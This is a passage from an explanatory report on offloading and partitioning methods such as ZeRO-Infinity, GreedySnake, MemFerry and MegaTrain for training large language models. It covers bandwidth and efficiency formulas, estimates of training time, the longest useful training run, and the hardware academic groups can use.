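The parameters now have to cross the slow link during every forward and backward pass, and ZeRO-Infinity speeds this up by using all of a server's links at once. In an earlier arrangement, one GPU fetched a layer's parameters over its own link and then passed them to the others, whose links sat idle. ZeRO-Infinity splits each layer's parameters among all the GPUs, which fetch their pieces at the same time and assemble the layer over the much faster connections between GPUs. In a server with 16 V100s, this raised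 the transfer rate from about 12 GB per second to 48 GB per second from host memory, or 25 GB per second from NVMe storage. Each additional server brings its own links, so 64 servers together can read more than 3 TB per second from host memory.

The software also records the order in which the model uses its layers, so that it can fetch parameters before the GPUs need them. While the GPUs compute one layer, the software assembles the next layer, copies the pieces of the second layer ahead from host memory, and reads the third layer ahead from disk. Gradients travel the opposite way at the same time.

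A single layer can also be too large for a GPU's memory. In a 10-trillion-parameter model, the parameters and gradients of the largest matrix would take 64 GB, twice the memory of a V100. ZeRO-Infinity cuts such a matrix into tiles and processes them one after another, so the GPU holds only one tile at a time. The researchers tested this on GPUs whose free memory they had deliberately broken into 2 GB pieces. Using 16 tiles raised the largest layer width they could run from about 8,000 to about 64,000.

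### How fast the link must be

Rajbhandari and colleagues derived a formula for the share of time a GPU spends computing if it does not compute and transfer data at the same time. This share depends on the GPU's speed, the link's bandwidth (the bytes it carries per second) and the arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the GPU performs for each byte transferred.

Suppose a training step takes C operations and moves D bytes. The intensity is then C/D. Computing takes C / speed seconds, and the transfer takes D / bandwidth seconds, which is the same as C / (intensity × bandwidth). Efficiency is the computing time divided by the total time. C appears in every term and cancels, leaving:

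efficiency = (intensity × bandwidth) / (intensity × bandwidth + peak speed)

Peak speed here means the highest speed the GPU reaches on real training when it never waits for data. Rajbhandari and colleagues measured it at about 70 trillion FLOP/s for a V100, well below the manufacturer's figure.

With activation checkpointing, a step takes 8 operations per parameter per token. The GPU loads each parameter three times, for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass, and sends out one gradient. These four 16-bit numbers take up 8 bytes per parameter. The intensity, which is the operations divided by the bytes, therefore equals the number of tokens the GPU processes per step. It does not depend on the size of the model, because a larger model increases transfer time and computing time by the same factor.

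Efficiency is 50% when intensity × bandwidth equals the GPU's peak speed. For a modern GPU that reaches 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a link that carries 50 GB per second, this happens at 4 × 10^14 / (5 × 10^10), or 8,000 tokens per GPU per step. Efficiency falls to 20% with 2,000 tokens and rises to 80% with 32,000.

Overlapping transfers with computation improves these figures. At 8,000 tokens, moving the data takes as long as computing, so a system that did both at once without interference would keep the GPU fully busy. At 2,000 tokens, even perfect overlap could not raise efficiency above 25%, because the transfers would take four times as long as the computation.

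Using all the links in a server greatly reduces the number of tokens needed. By the same formula, a V100 needs about 5,800 tokens to reach 50% efficiency at 12 GB per second, but only about 1,500 at 48 GB per second. The GPUs then have to pass the parameters to one another, which Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate takes a bandwidth of about 70 GB per second for V100s. All these requirements rise in proportion to the GPUs' speed.

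Larger batches do not reduce the slowdown from moving activation checkpoints, because the checkpoints grow with the number of tokens, just as the computation does. Wider layers do reduce it, because they need more arithmetic for each number in a checkpoint. In the ZeRO-Infinity tests, moving checkpoints to host memory slowed training by a factor of up to 1.2 for narrow models and made little difference for layers 32,000 or more wide.

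### Why optimizer states on disk need large batches

Each step reads all the optimizer states once and writes them back once. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes of optimizer states per parameter instead of 12 because they include a 32-bit copy of the gradient, which brings their total for the model states to 20 bytes. Reading and writing 16 bytes moves 32 bytes per parameter, four times the traffic for the parameters and gradients, so the intensity is only a quarter of the number of tokens.

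Disks also have less bandwidth. Yuan and colleagues list 5 to 14 GB per second for NVMe storage. The table applies the formula to the same GPU, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, with different connections.

| Connection | Bandwidth | Tokens per step for 50% efficiency, parameters and gradients | Tokens per step for 50% efficiency, optimizer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GH200's link between CPU and GPU, one direction | 450 GB/s | 900 | 3,600 |
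| Link in the example above | 50 GB/s | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| PCIe Gen 4, as measured for MegaTrain | 26 GB/s | 15,000 | 62,000 |
| NVMe storage | 10 GB/s | 40,000 | 160,000 |

ZeRO-Offload keeps the optimizer states in host memory and calculates the update on the CPU, so the states never cross the link to the GPU. If the states are on disk instead, the CPU has to read them into host memory in pieces and write them back. For a 65-billion-parameter model, this moves about 2.1 TB per step, which takes three and a half minutes at 10 GB per second, regardless of batch size.

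This time is also harder to overlap with computation, because the GPU can use a layer's parameters as soon as they arrive, but an update cannot begin until the gradients are complete. ZeRO-Infinity reads, updates and writes different pieces at the same time, and it spreads the work over all the servers in a cluster, each with its own drives. A developer with one server has to process more text between updates instead. On a single GPU, a batch of 160,000 tokens makes each step long, but it need not harm learning, since it is still small compared with the 4-million-token batches of a large training run.

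### What the ZeRO-Infinity experiments measured

Rajbhandari and colleagues used up to 512 V100 GPUs, each with 32 GB of memory, in 32 servers. Each server had 16 GPUs, 1.5 TB of host memory and 28 TB of NVMe storage. They trained GPT-like language models on texts of 1,024 tokens.

On all 512 GPUs, the largest model had 32 trillion parameters. The best existing combination of data, model and pipeline parallelism reached about 650 billion on the same machines. At 20 bytes per parameter, the larger model's states would take 640 TB. The GPUs together had 16 TB of memory, but the drives could hold almost 900 TB.

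Both approaches could handle 500 billion parameters, and they were about equally fast at that size. On larger models, ZeRO-Infinity reached up to 49 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Its speed fell from 43 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on a model with 10 trillion parameters to 34 trillion on one with 20 trillion. The researchers attribute this drop to the small batch size, not the disks, since both models used NVMe storage. Host memory had too little room for the larger model's activation checkpoints, which limited the batch to an average of 1.25 texts per GPU.

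Training a trillion-parameter model sped up more than proportionally when the number of GPUs rose from 64 to 512, because each additional server also added disks, links and CPUs.

In another test, they used a single server with 16 GPUs and changed only where the model states were stored. With basic data parallelism, the server could handle 1.4 billion parameters. Moving gradients and optimizer states to host memory raised this to 13 billion, and moving the parameters there too raised it to nearly 100 billion. With NVMe storage, the server could run a model with a trillion parameters. For models of up to 100 billion parameters, each GPU exceeded 40 trillion FLOP/s. The researchers presented the single-server setup as a way to fine-tune large models.

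All these runs measured capacity and speed, and the researchers did not train any of the models to completion. They noted that training models with tens of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time would still require far more computing power.

### Using each layer for more text

Processing a large batch in small groups requires extra data transfer when the parameters are not kept on the GPU. Existing systems such as ZeRO-Infinity take one group of texts through the whole model before starting the next, so they load every parameter twice for each group. They also fetch the running total of the gradients, add to it and send it back.

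*GreedySnake* (Yin and Qian, 2025) instead takes all the groups through one layer before loading the next. It loads each parameter only twice per step, however many groups there are, and it adds up a layer's gradients on the GPU and sends out the total once.

For a 65-billion-parameter model and eight groups, their formulas give about 6 TB of parameter and gradient traffic under the old order and about 0.5 TB under the new one. The new order requires the GPU to store and reload more activations, because it leaves each group after every layer and returns to it later. This trade is usually worthwhile in large models because a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, while the activations passed between layers grow only in proportion to the width.

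The new order also leaves more time to update the optimizer states on disk. Once all the groups have gone backward through a layer, the CPU can update that layer while the GPU works on other layers. Part of the update can continue into the next step, as long as each layer is ready before the GPU reaches it.

Yin and Qian compared the highest training speeds that GreedySnake and ZeRO-Infinity reached as the batch size increased. With a 65-billion-parameter model, GreedySnake was 1.96 times as fast as ZeRO-Infinity on one A100 GPU and 1.93 times as fast on four. With a 175-billion-parameter model on one A100, it was 2.53 times as fast. These speeds do not mean that a single A100 finished training a model of this size.

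### Computing directly on host memory

A GPU can also read host memory directly during a calculation, without first copying the data to its own memory. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, use this to reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. When they trained GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload, the GPU was idle about a third of the time.

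Direct access suits some layers better than others. A language model's embedding layer is a large table with a row of numbers for each possible token. Copying the table takes a long time, but using it requires little arithmetic. In tests with BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, direct access made the forward pass through this layer much faster. It slowed down layers that consist of matrix multiplications, because the GPU had to do a lot of arithmetic on data that arrived slowly.

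MemFerry therefore mixes the two methods. In the forward pass, the GPU computes some layers directly from host memory while the system copies the parameters of others over the link. If time allows, the system also copies some of the remaining layers before the backward pass produces gradients. Another version writes gradients straight into host memory, which saves GPU memory but slows the backward pass.

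On V100 and A100 GPUs, MemFerry was up to 1.68 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, and 1.32 times as fast on average. The version that writes gradients to host memory could train models up to 1.52 times as large. Yao and colleagues also adapted the system to Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 of the company's Ascend processors. On up to eight of these processors, it reduced the time per step by up to 20.7% compared with DeepSpeed, the Microsoft software library that includes ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity. The headline results don't measure the quality of the trained models.

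### A hundred billion parameters on one GPU

MegaTrain goes further than ZeRO-Offload by using the GPU only for calculation. It keeps all the model states in host memory and sends the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU's memory has to hold the widest layer and some activations, but not the whole model.

The GPU has two buffers for parameters. While it computes one layer from one buffer, the next layer's parameters load into the other. In the backward pass, which uses activation checkpointing, the GPU sends each layer's gradients to host memory immediately, and the CPU then updates the parameters. When Yuan and colleagues used only one buffer, speed fell from 266 to 183 trillion FLOP/s.

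*Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) described nearly the same design earlier in the year and reported largely the same measurements, so the two papers count as one set of evidence. According to *Horizon-LM*, training can run at full speed only if transferring a layer takes no longer than computing the layer next to it.

The largest model in these tests was GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters. It ran on one H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory, in a server with 1.5 TB of host memory. MegaTrain stores 12 bytes per parameter, so the model states take 1.44 TB and just fit in host memory. Holding them in GPU memory would take 11 H200s.

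GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model of the same size. Offloading is less efficient for a given batch, because a large batch can require nearly all the experts to cross the link while each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. The largest ordinary model in the tests had 72 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues report high GPU utilisation for both models, but they give numerical speeds only for models of up to 43 billion parameters.

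The MegaTrain paper compares MegaTrain with DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 3, set to offload to host memory, using smaller models on several machines. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| GPU | Host memory | Parameters | MegaTrain | ZeRO stage 3 with offloading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, 96 GB | 480 GB | 14 billion | 264 | about 143 | 1.8 |
| A100, 80 GB | 600 GB | 7 billion | 128 | 36 | 3.6 |
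| A100, 80 GB | 600 GB | 14 billion | 122 | 10 | 12.2 |
| RTX A6000, 48 GB | 251 GB | 7 billion | 56 | 28 | 2.0 |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 251 GB | 7 billion | 35 | 27 | 1.3 |

MegaTrain could also train models that were too large for the older software to fit in memory. These included a 32-billion-parameter model on the A100, at 114 trillion FLOP/s, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, at 30 trillion FLOP/s.

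The ratios vary too much to say how much faster MegaTrain is in general. The GH200 has an unusually fast link between CPU and GPU, which helps software that hides transfers poorly. On the A100, the older software reached only 3% of the GPU's peak with the 14-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues say they tuned it according to the official recommendations, but they could have used ZeRO-Offload's original arrangement instead of stage 3. The model's 16-bit parameters take 28 GB and fit easily on an 80 GB GPU. The original arrangement would have left them there and moved only 4 bytes per parameter per step. Using this arrangement and a large batch, Ren and colleagues achieved 40 trillion FLOP/s on a 10-billion-parameter model in 2021, with a much slower GPU.

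Part of MegaTrain's measured gain comes from larger batches and not from faster transfers, although making room for those batches is an advantage of the design. On the RTX 3090, MegaTrain processed five texts at a time, while ZeRO stage 3 processed only one because it ran out of memory with two. On the GH200, MegaTrain reached 285 trillion FLOP/s with a 7-billion-parameter model by processing about 163,000 tokens in each step, which took 27 seconds.

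MegaTrain can be slower than older systems when memory is plentiful. On a small, four-layer model, it ran at 406 trillion FLOP/s on the GH200, compared with 455 for ZeRO stage 3 and 501 for PyTorch's FSDP with offloading. The older systems slowed sharply as they approached their memory limits. MegaTrain was 1.17 times as fast as ZeRO stage 3 with a 42-layer model, but nearly six times as fast with 84 layers.

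A system's results can also change on another machine. Yuan and colleagues ran the published code of Ratel, a system that uses disks to fine-tune models on consumer GPUs, on their GH200. Ratel reached only 2 to 11 trillion FLOP/s, and they suspect slow disk access was the cause.

To check that MegaTrain trains models correctly, the MegaTrain paper fine-tunes models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 276,500 mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.99% of the test problems after training with MegaTrain and 88.93% after training with ZeRO stage 3. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92.52% and 92.41%. The paper does not report such a test for the 72-billion or 120-billion-parameter models, and it does not train any model from scratch.

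The MegaTrain paper's title refers to "full precision", but MegaTrain stores parameters and gradients as 16-bit numbers and only Adam's averages as 32-bit numbers. It uses 12 bytes per parameter because it omits the 32-bit master weights, which normally keep small updates from disappearing through rounding. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than training a large model from scratch, so a short fine-tuning test may not reveal errors that build up slowly over a longer run.

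## Holding a model and finishing its training

Saying that a machine "can train" a large model may mean that it has enough memory to hold the model states, or that it can perform the required operations in a useful amount of time. Partitioning and offloading help a model fit in memory but don't reduce the number of operations, so a machine that can hold a model may still need centuries to finish training it.

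In the ZeRO paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues projected that a trillion-parameter model could fit on 1,024 GPUs, but warned that finishing its training in a reasonable time would take an exaflop system, which performs 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 67 times the average speed of their own 400-GPU cluster. They repeated the warning about compute after developing ZeRO-Infinity, which moved the model states to disk.

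The ZeRO-Infinity paper also describes a case in which memory, not speed, is the obstacle. Sixteen GPUs would have been fast enough to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but the usual methods needed 128 to hold the model states. In their paper on Horizon-LM, Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that memory limits fine-tuning and similar work on finished models, while compute limits pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

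Other statements don't distinguish between holding a model and finishing its training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding disks to MegaTrain could bring "trillion-parameter training within reach of everyday systems". This may be true of a short fine-tuning run, but pre-training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take a single modern GPU about 9,500 years.

### How long one GPU would take

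Suppose a GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, as in the earlier examples, or about 40% of the peak rate of NVIDIA's H100. It performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. The table shows how long different numbers of these GPUs would need, assuming speed rises in proportion to their number.

| Training compute | One GPU | Eight GPUs | 1,000 GPUs | GPUs needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
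| 10^23 FLOP | 8 years | 1 year | 3 days | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 years | 99 years | 290 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 years | 990 years | 8 years | 32,000 |

Newer GPUs are faster, but even one five times as fast would take about 160 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The largest model that MegaTrain held on one GPU had 120 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2.4 trillion tokens, with every parameter active for every token, would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 2.4 × 10^12), or 137 years at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

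That figure assumes offloading takes no time. Yuan and colleagues measured a little over 250 trillion FLOP/s with a 32-billion-parameter model on a GH200. They counted six operations per parameter per token, plus attention, and left out recomputation, so their speeds can be used in the formula without adjustment. At 250 trillion FLOP/s, training the 120-billion-parameter model would take about 220 years. It could take longer, because the H200 server that held the larger model has a slower link between GPU and host memory than the GH200.

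Consumer hardware shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. With MegaTrain, an RTX 3090 processed 341 tokens per second while training a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, it could fine-tune the model on 29 million tokens in a day. Pre-training on 280 billion tokens, the same 20 tokens per parameter as in the previous example, would take 26 years.

### When memory is the tighter limit

A rough calculation, not a published result, shows which limit a developer reaches first. Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, M the memory of one GPU in bytes, F its sustained speed in FLOP/s, and T the time allowed in seconds. At 16 bytes per parameter and 6 operations per parameter per token:

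GPUs needed to hold the model states = 16P / M

GPUs needed to finish on time = 6PD / (FT)

The developer needs whichever number is larger. Memory is the tighter limit when 16P / M is greater than 6PD / (FT). P appears on both sides and cancels, leaving:

D < 16FT / (6M)

Whether a developer reaches the limit on memory or computation first therefore depends on how much text they want to train on and how soon the training has to finish. It doesn't depend on the size of the model, because doubling the parameters doubles both the memory and the operations required.

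For 80 GB GPUs and a 90-day run, the crossover is 16 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 / (6 × 8 × 10^10), or about 100 billion tokens. For a one-week run, it is about 8 billion. A developer training on fewer tokens than this needs more GPUs to hold the model than to finish on time, so memory-efficient methods can reduce the number of GPUs needed. If the developer trains on more tokens, that number depends on compute instead.

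The model states of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 14 GPUs. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens within 90 days would require only two GPUs' worth of computation, so a developer who moved the model states to host memory could in principle use two GPUs instead of 14. Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens in the same time would require about 2,000 GPUs, and offloading would not reduce that number.

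Memory savings also lower the crossover. For the 90-day run, it falls from about 100 billion tokens at 16 bytes per parameter to 45 billion at 7 bytes. Offloading lowers it much further, because host memory then counts towards M. With 1.5 TB of host memory per GPU, MegaTrain's 12 bytes per parameter and a speed of 250 trillion FLOP/s, the crossover is about 2.6 billion tokens. A developer with that machine will run out of time before memory on all but small jobs.

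A better chip changes the crossover only if it changes the ratio of speed to memory. A GPU with twice the speed and twice the memory has the same crossover.

For mixture-of-experts models, memory depends on the total parameters and computation only on the active ones, so the parameter counts no longer cancel. The crossover becomes:

D < 16FT / (6M) × (total parameters / active parameters)

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token. The ratio of total to active parameters is 20, so the crossover for a 90-day run rises from about 100 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. Memory-efficient methods can therefore reduce the number of GPUs for runs on many more tokens than they could with an ordinary model.

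### A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens

An ordinary trillion-parameter model has 16 TB of model states, which fit on 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. Training it on 20 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take those 200 GPUs 48 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 39,000 GPUs, nearly 200 times as many as it takes to hold the model.

Offloading can further reduce the number of GPUs needed to hold a model. ZeRO-Infinity ran a trillion-parameter model on a single server with 16 GPUs. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, far more than the V100s in that test, training on 20 trillion tokens would take the server about 590 years. Finishing in 90 days would still require 39,000 GPUs at that speed.

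Even the exaflop system that Rajbhandari and colleagues hoped for would need almost four years to finish this run, which uses far more text than their estimate assumed.

The mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters needs a twentieth of the computation, so about 1,900 GPUs could train it on the same text in 90 days. This reduction comes from the design of the model, not from partitioning or offloading. The 1,900 GPUs are still almost ten times the 200 that could hold the model states.

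A developer with 39,000 GPUs still has reason to use partitioning, because no single GPU can hold the 16 TB of model states. Partitioning also leaves room for larger batches, which can make each GPU faster and so raise F in the formula.

The hardware's peak rate limits this gain. A run that already achieves 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Even at 100% of peak, which no run can reach, the ordinary trillion-parameter model would need more than 15,000 GPUs to finish in 90 days.

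### Activations and slow links

The formula leaves out activations and temporary data, so holding a model takes more GPUs in practice. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that the conventional combination of data, model and pipeline parallelism needs 320 GPUs with 80 GB each to fit a trillion parameters, not the 200 calculated above, partly because they count 20 bytes per parameter rather than 16. Using 320 GPUs raises the 90-day crossover from about 100 billion tokens to about 170 billion, still far below the trillions of tokens in a large pre-training run.

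Slow transfers have the opposite effect because they reduce F. The developer then needs more GPUs to finish on time and reaches the compute limit with less text. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. In *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), each training step of a 20-billion-parameter model took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer states in host memory, and 67 seconds with those states on NVMe drives. At 67 seconds per step, a run that takes three months with everything in GPU memory would take more than 40 years.

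This 170-fold slowdown is close to a worst case, because each step processed very little text relative to the time spent moving the optimizer states. The tests used a server with four H100s, which at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each could process only about 5,000 tokens in 0.4 seconds. A step with 4 million tokens would keep the same GPUs busy for about five minutes. If the software moved the optimizer states only once per step, a 67-second delay would add about a fifth to the training time.

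Offloading to disk also slows training proportionally less when training is already slow for other reasons. Maurya and colleagues found that the slowdown from disks was about seven times smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model on several servers, because communication between the servers already took up much of each step. Their system made steps 2.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed's by using the cluster's shared storage alongside the local drives and by reusing data still in host memory. Improvements like this bring an offloaded run closer to the speed of a run in GPU memory, which is the speed already used in the 137-year estimate.

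### The longest useful training run

A developer with too few GPUs could run them for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that this stops making sense after a certain point, because a competitor who starts later with better hardware will overtake the long run.

Their basic model has a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. The developer can buy chips now and use them for the whole period, or wait for better chips and use them for less time. Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. Chips bought at time S, for a run that ends at the deadline T, then deliver a total amount of computation proportional to:

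e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting slightly longer to start raises hardware price-performance at a proportional rate g and reduces the time left for training, T − S, at a proportional rate 1/(T − S). The total computation is greatest when these rates are equal, so the best length for the run is 1/g. In 2022, price-performance was doubling about every 2.5 years, which makes g about 0.28 per year and the best length about 3.6 years.

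Developers can also gain by starting later because training methods are improving, which gets more from the same number of operations, and because their budgets have been growing. Sevilla and colleagues add the growth rates together, which shortens the optimal run. But a growing budget is not a reason to delay the start if the developer can buy more chips during the run.

| What improves over time | Longest useful run |
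|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and training methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, training methods and budgets, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, training methods and budgets | 6.5 months |

The rate of improvement in training methods is the weakest input. The 2022 estimate came from image recognition, and the researchers suspected that actual progress was faster. A later analysis by Epoch AI, the research institute that published the original argument, assumes that each year better methods triple the value of each operation and hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35. Under these assumptions, the longest useful run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

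Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, although the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. For notable AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI puts the growth since 2010 at a factor of 1.2 a year.

The model is simplified. New chips arrive in generations, not continuously, so waiting a few months may bring no better hardware. The model also counts the full price of the chips toward one run, although their owner can reuse them later. A developer who rents has even less reason to choose a long run, because the same money can rent many GPUs at once, close to the deadline. The calculation is more convincing as a rough upper limit for competitive developers than as a description of how they plan.

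### An actor who is willing to wait

Not every developer has a deadline. Sevilla and colleagues respond to this objection that, among many laboratories starting at different times, the one that chose a run close to the optimal length will release the model trained with the most compute. This explains why slow developers fall behind the frontier, but a government or company that wants a model of a certain ability may not mind being late.

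Such an actor needs fewer GPUs if it trains for longer. Taking three years instead of 90 days cuts the number by a factor of 12, from about 3,200 to 260 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and from 32,000 to 2,600 for 10^26. But the total stays at about 7 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP, so a longer run saves little money for anyone who can rent GPUs. It mainly helps those who already own some GPUs or cannot get many at once.

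Even a patient actor will usually finish sooner by waiting for better hardware than by starting a very long run now. If price-performance kept growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, someone who can afford only one GPU and faces the 137-year run described above could wait about 12 years, spend the same money on newer hardware, and finish in a little over three more. No one can be confident that the trend will last that long, but waiting would be the better choice even if it ended much sooner.

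An actor who cannot buy newer chips, for instance because of export controls, has a stronger case for starting early, but better training methods still make some delay worthwhile. With methods improving threefold a year, an actor facing a three-year run could wait about 13 months and then reach the same level of ability in 11 months of training, finishing a year sooner. This works only if other developers publish their improvements and the improvements suit older hardware. If those developers keep their methods secret, a run of several years may be the actor's best option. Even a ten-year run at 10^25 FLOP would need a cluster of about 80 GPUs throughout.

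## Who has gained the ability to train large models

Whether a group has gained the ability to train large models depends on the hardware it can use and the models it wants to train. A student or hobbyist may have one or two consumer GPUs. A university group usually has a share of a server, and a start-up can rent as many GPUs as its investors will fund. Public research programmes and states may have thousands of GPUs, while frontier companies build whole data centres.

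The training runs differ even more. Pre-training Pythia-1B, a small open language model from a non-profit research group, takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, over 200,000 times as much. A method that lets a university afford to train Pythia-1B may still leave it unable to train Grok-3.

### What academics had in 2024

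*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April survey that asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. The sample was small and self-selected, recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60% of respondents were PhD students.

A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory, the A6000 with 48 GB and the A100 with 80 GB. Only 10% had access to H100s, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPUs.

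Few could rent more, as 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Reserving a server with eight A100s from Amazon for five years also cost about $650,000, while buying one cost less than $200,000.

Of the respondents, 41% were at institutions whose cluster did not support running one job on several servers. They could split a model's training state only across the GPUs in one server. Others complained of waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

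Most respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run finished ones or train small ones. Only 17% reported pre-training, all of it on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Access varied widely between institutions. One professor at an American liberal arts college had a single desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a large H100 cluster soon, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that it would have 10,000 GPUs.

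### Testing what this hardware could train

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such machines would need to repeat known training runs with the original settings. They spent about 2,000 GPU-hours testing nearly 3,000 configurations. The tests included language and vision models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

For each model and machine, they searched for the fastest combination of three memory-saving methods: activation checkpointing, partitioning, and offloading to host memory. For partitioning, they tried ZeRO's three stages and PyTorch's equivalents of stages 2 and 3, each with and without offloading. Including the runs without partitioning, and with checkpointing either on or off, this makes 22 combinations for a machine with several GPUs. All of them also used faster software that has no drawback for the user, such as optimized attention code.

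The table shows the shortest training times they found for four sizes of Pythia, in days.

| Parameters | Two RTX 3090s | Eight RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 69 | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 109 | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,040 | 177 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 7,157 | 1,250 | 170 | 32 |

The paper's main example is Pythia-1B, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. The table lists the same run at 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, the run would have taken 41 days on the four A100s.

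The researchers estimated these training times without completing the runs. For each configuration, they timed three forward and backward passes and three parameter updates on random data, then multiplied to get the time for a full run.

The 18-day estimate also looks too optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues put the training compute of Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. To finish in 18 days, each of four A100s would have to sustain about 305 trillion FLOP/s. That is 98% of the chip's peak rate as given in the paper, far above the typical 20% to 60%. The same calculation gives 72% and 79% of peak for the two larger models on eight A100s. At 60% of peak, four A100s would need about 30 days to train Pythia-1B, which is still feasible for a university group that can wait.

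### How much memory savings contributed

Memory savings explain little of the improvement for Pythia-1B. The fastest setting on four A100s used stage 1 of ZeRO, without checkpointing or offloading. Partitioning cut each GPU's share of the optimizer states from about 12 GB to 3 GB, and each GPU could then process 16 texts at a time, compared with eight on a single A100. But by the same estimates, a single A100 without partitioning would take 72 days, the same number of GPU-days as the four GPUs need together.

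Memory was an obstacle for larger models. With default settings, the 2.8-billion-parameter model would not run on any of the machines tested, even one with eight H100s. Across all 20 combinations of five Pythia sizes and four GPU types, nine were impossible with default settings. All 20 were possible with the best settings, provided there was more than one GPU. Part of this improvement came from the faster software, which can also save memory. On a single A100, that software alone allowed the 2.8-billion-parameter model to run, without any of the three memory-saving methods.

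"Possible" here means only that the model fits in memory. Two RTX 3090s can hold the 6.9-billion-parameter model but would take almost 20 years to train it.

Offloading was among the fastest settings mainly where memory was very tight, and even there it was slow. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, four RTX 3090s had to offload and would take 485 days. Eight had enough memory to train without offloading or checkpointing and would take 177 days. Doubling the number of GPUs would therefore make training 2.7 times as fast.

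Users also have to choose the methods carefully. In some settings, the best combination cut training time by up to 71% compared with the faster software alone, because the freed memory made room for larger batches. But the median combination was 1.7 times slower than using no memory-saving method. Khandelwal and colleagues released software that finds a good combination automatically, in about two hours on average. Before that, a group without an experienced engineer could easily have lost more time than it gained.

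Hardware prices also limit who can train models. At 2024 prices, two RTX 3090s in a desktop computer cost about $4,000 and would take more than 100 days to train Pythia-1B. Four H100s in a server cost about $130,000 and would take eight days. If an owner kept the server busy for five years, one such run would account for only about $600 of its price, but many university groups have difficulty finding the $130,000 to buy it.

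The survey and benchmark describe 2024 hardware, and a group that buys GPUs today gets more speed for its money. But the models that researchers want to study have also grown. Even in 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues noted that OLMo-1B, another open model about the size of Pythia-1B, had been trained on ten times as many tokens. On the same four A100s, that run would take about six months by their estimates, and nearly ten months at 60% of the chips' peak rate.

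### Larger runs outside the biggest companies

Several groups outside the biggest companies have trained much larger models. BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, has 176 billion parameters, and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B has 130 billion. Maurya and colleagues list both among models trained in mixed precision. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take 2.8 TB for BLOOM and 2.1 TB for GLM-130B. Without offloading, BLOOM would need at least 36 GPUs with 80 GB each to hold them, and GLM-130B at least 26, far more than a typical academic in the survey could use.

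The table compares the training compute of models from different kinds of developer. The Pythia figures come from Khandelwal and colleagues and the rest from Epoch AI. The last column shows how many GPUs it would take to finish each run in 90 days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU, not how many the developers used.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | GPUs for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
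| Pythia-1B | Non-profit research group | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Non-profit research group | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 |
| Inflection-2 | US start-up | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| Metabrain | Saudi oil company Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,500 |
| Mistral Large 2 | French start-up | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,800 |
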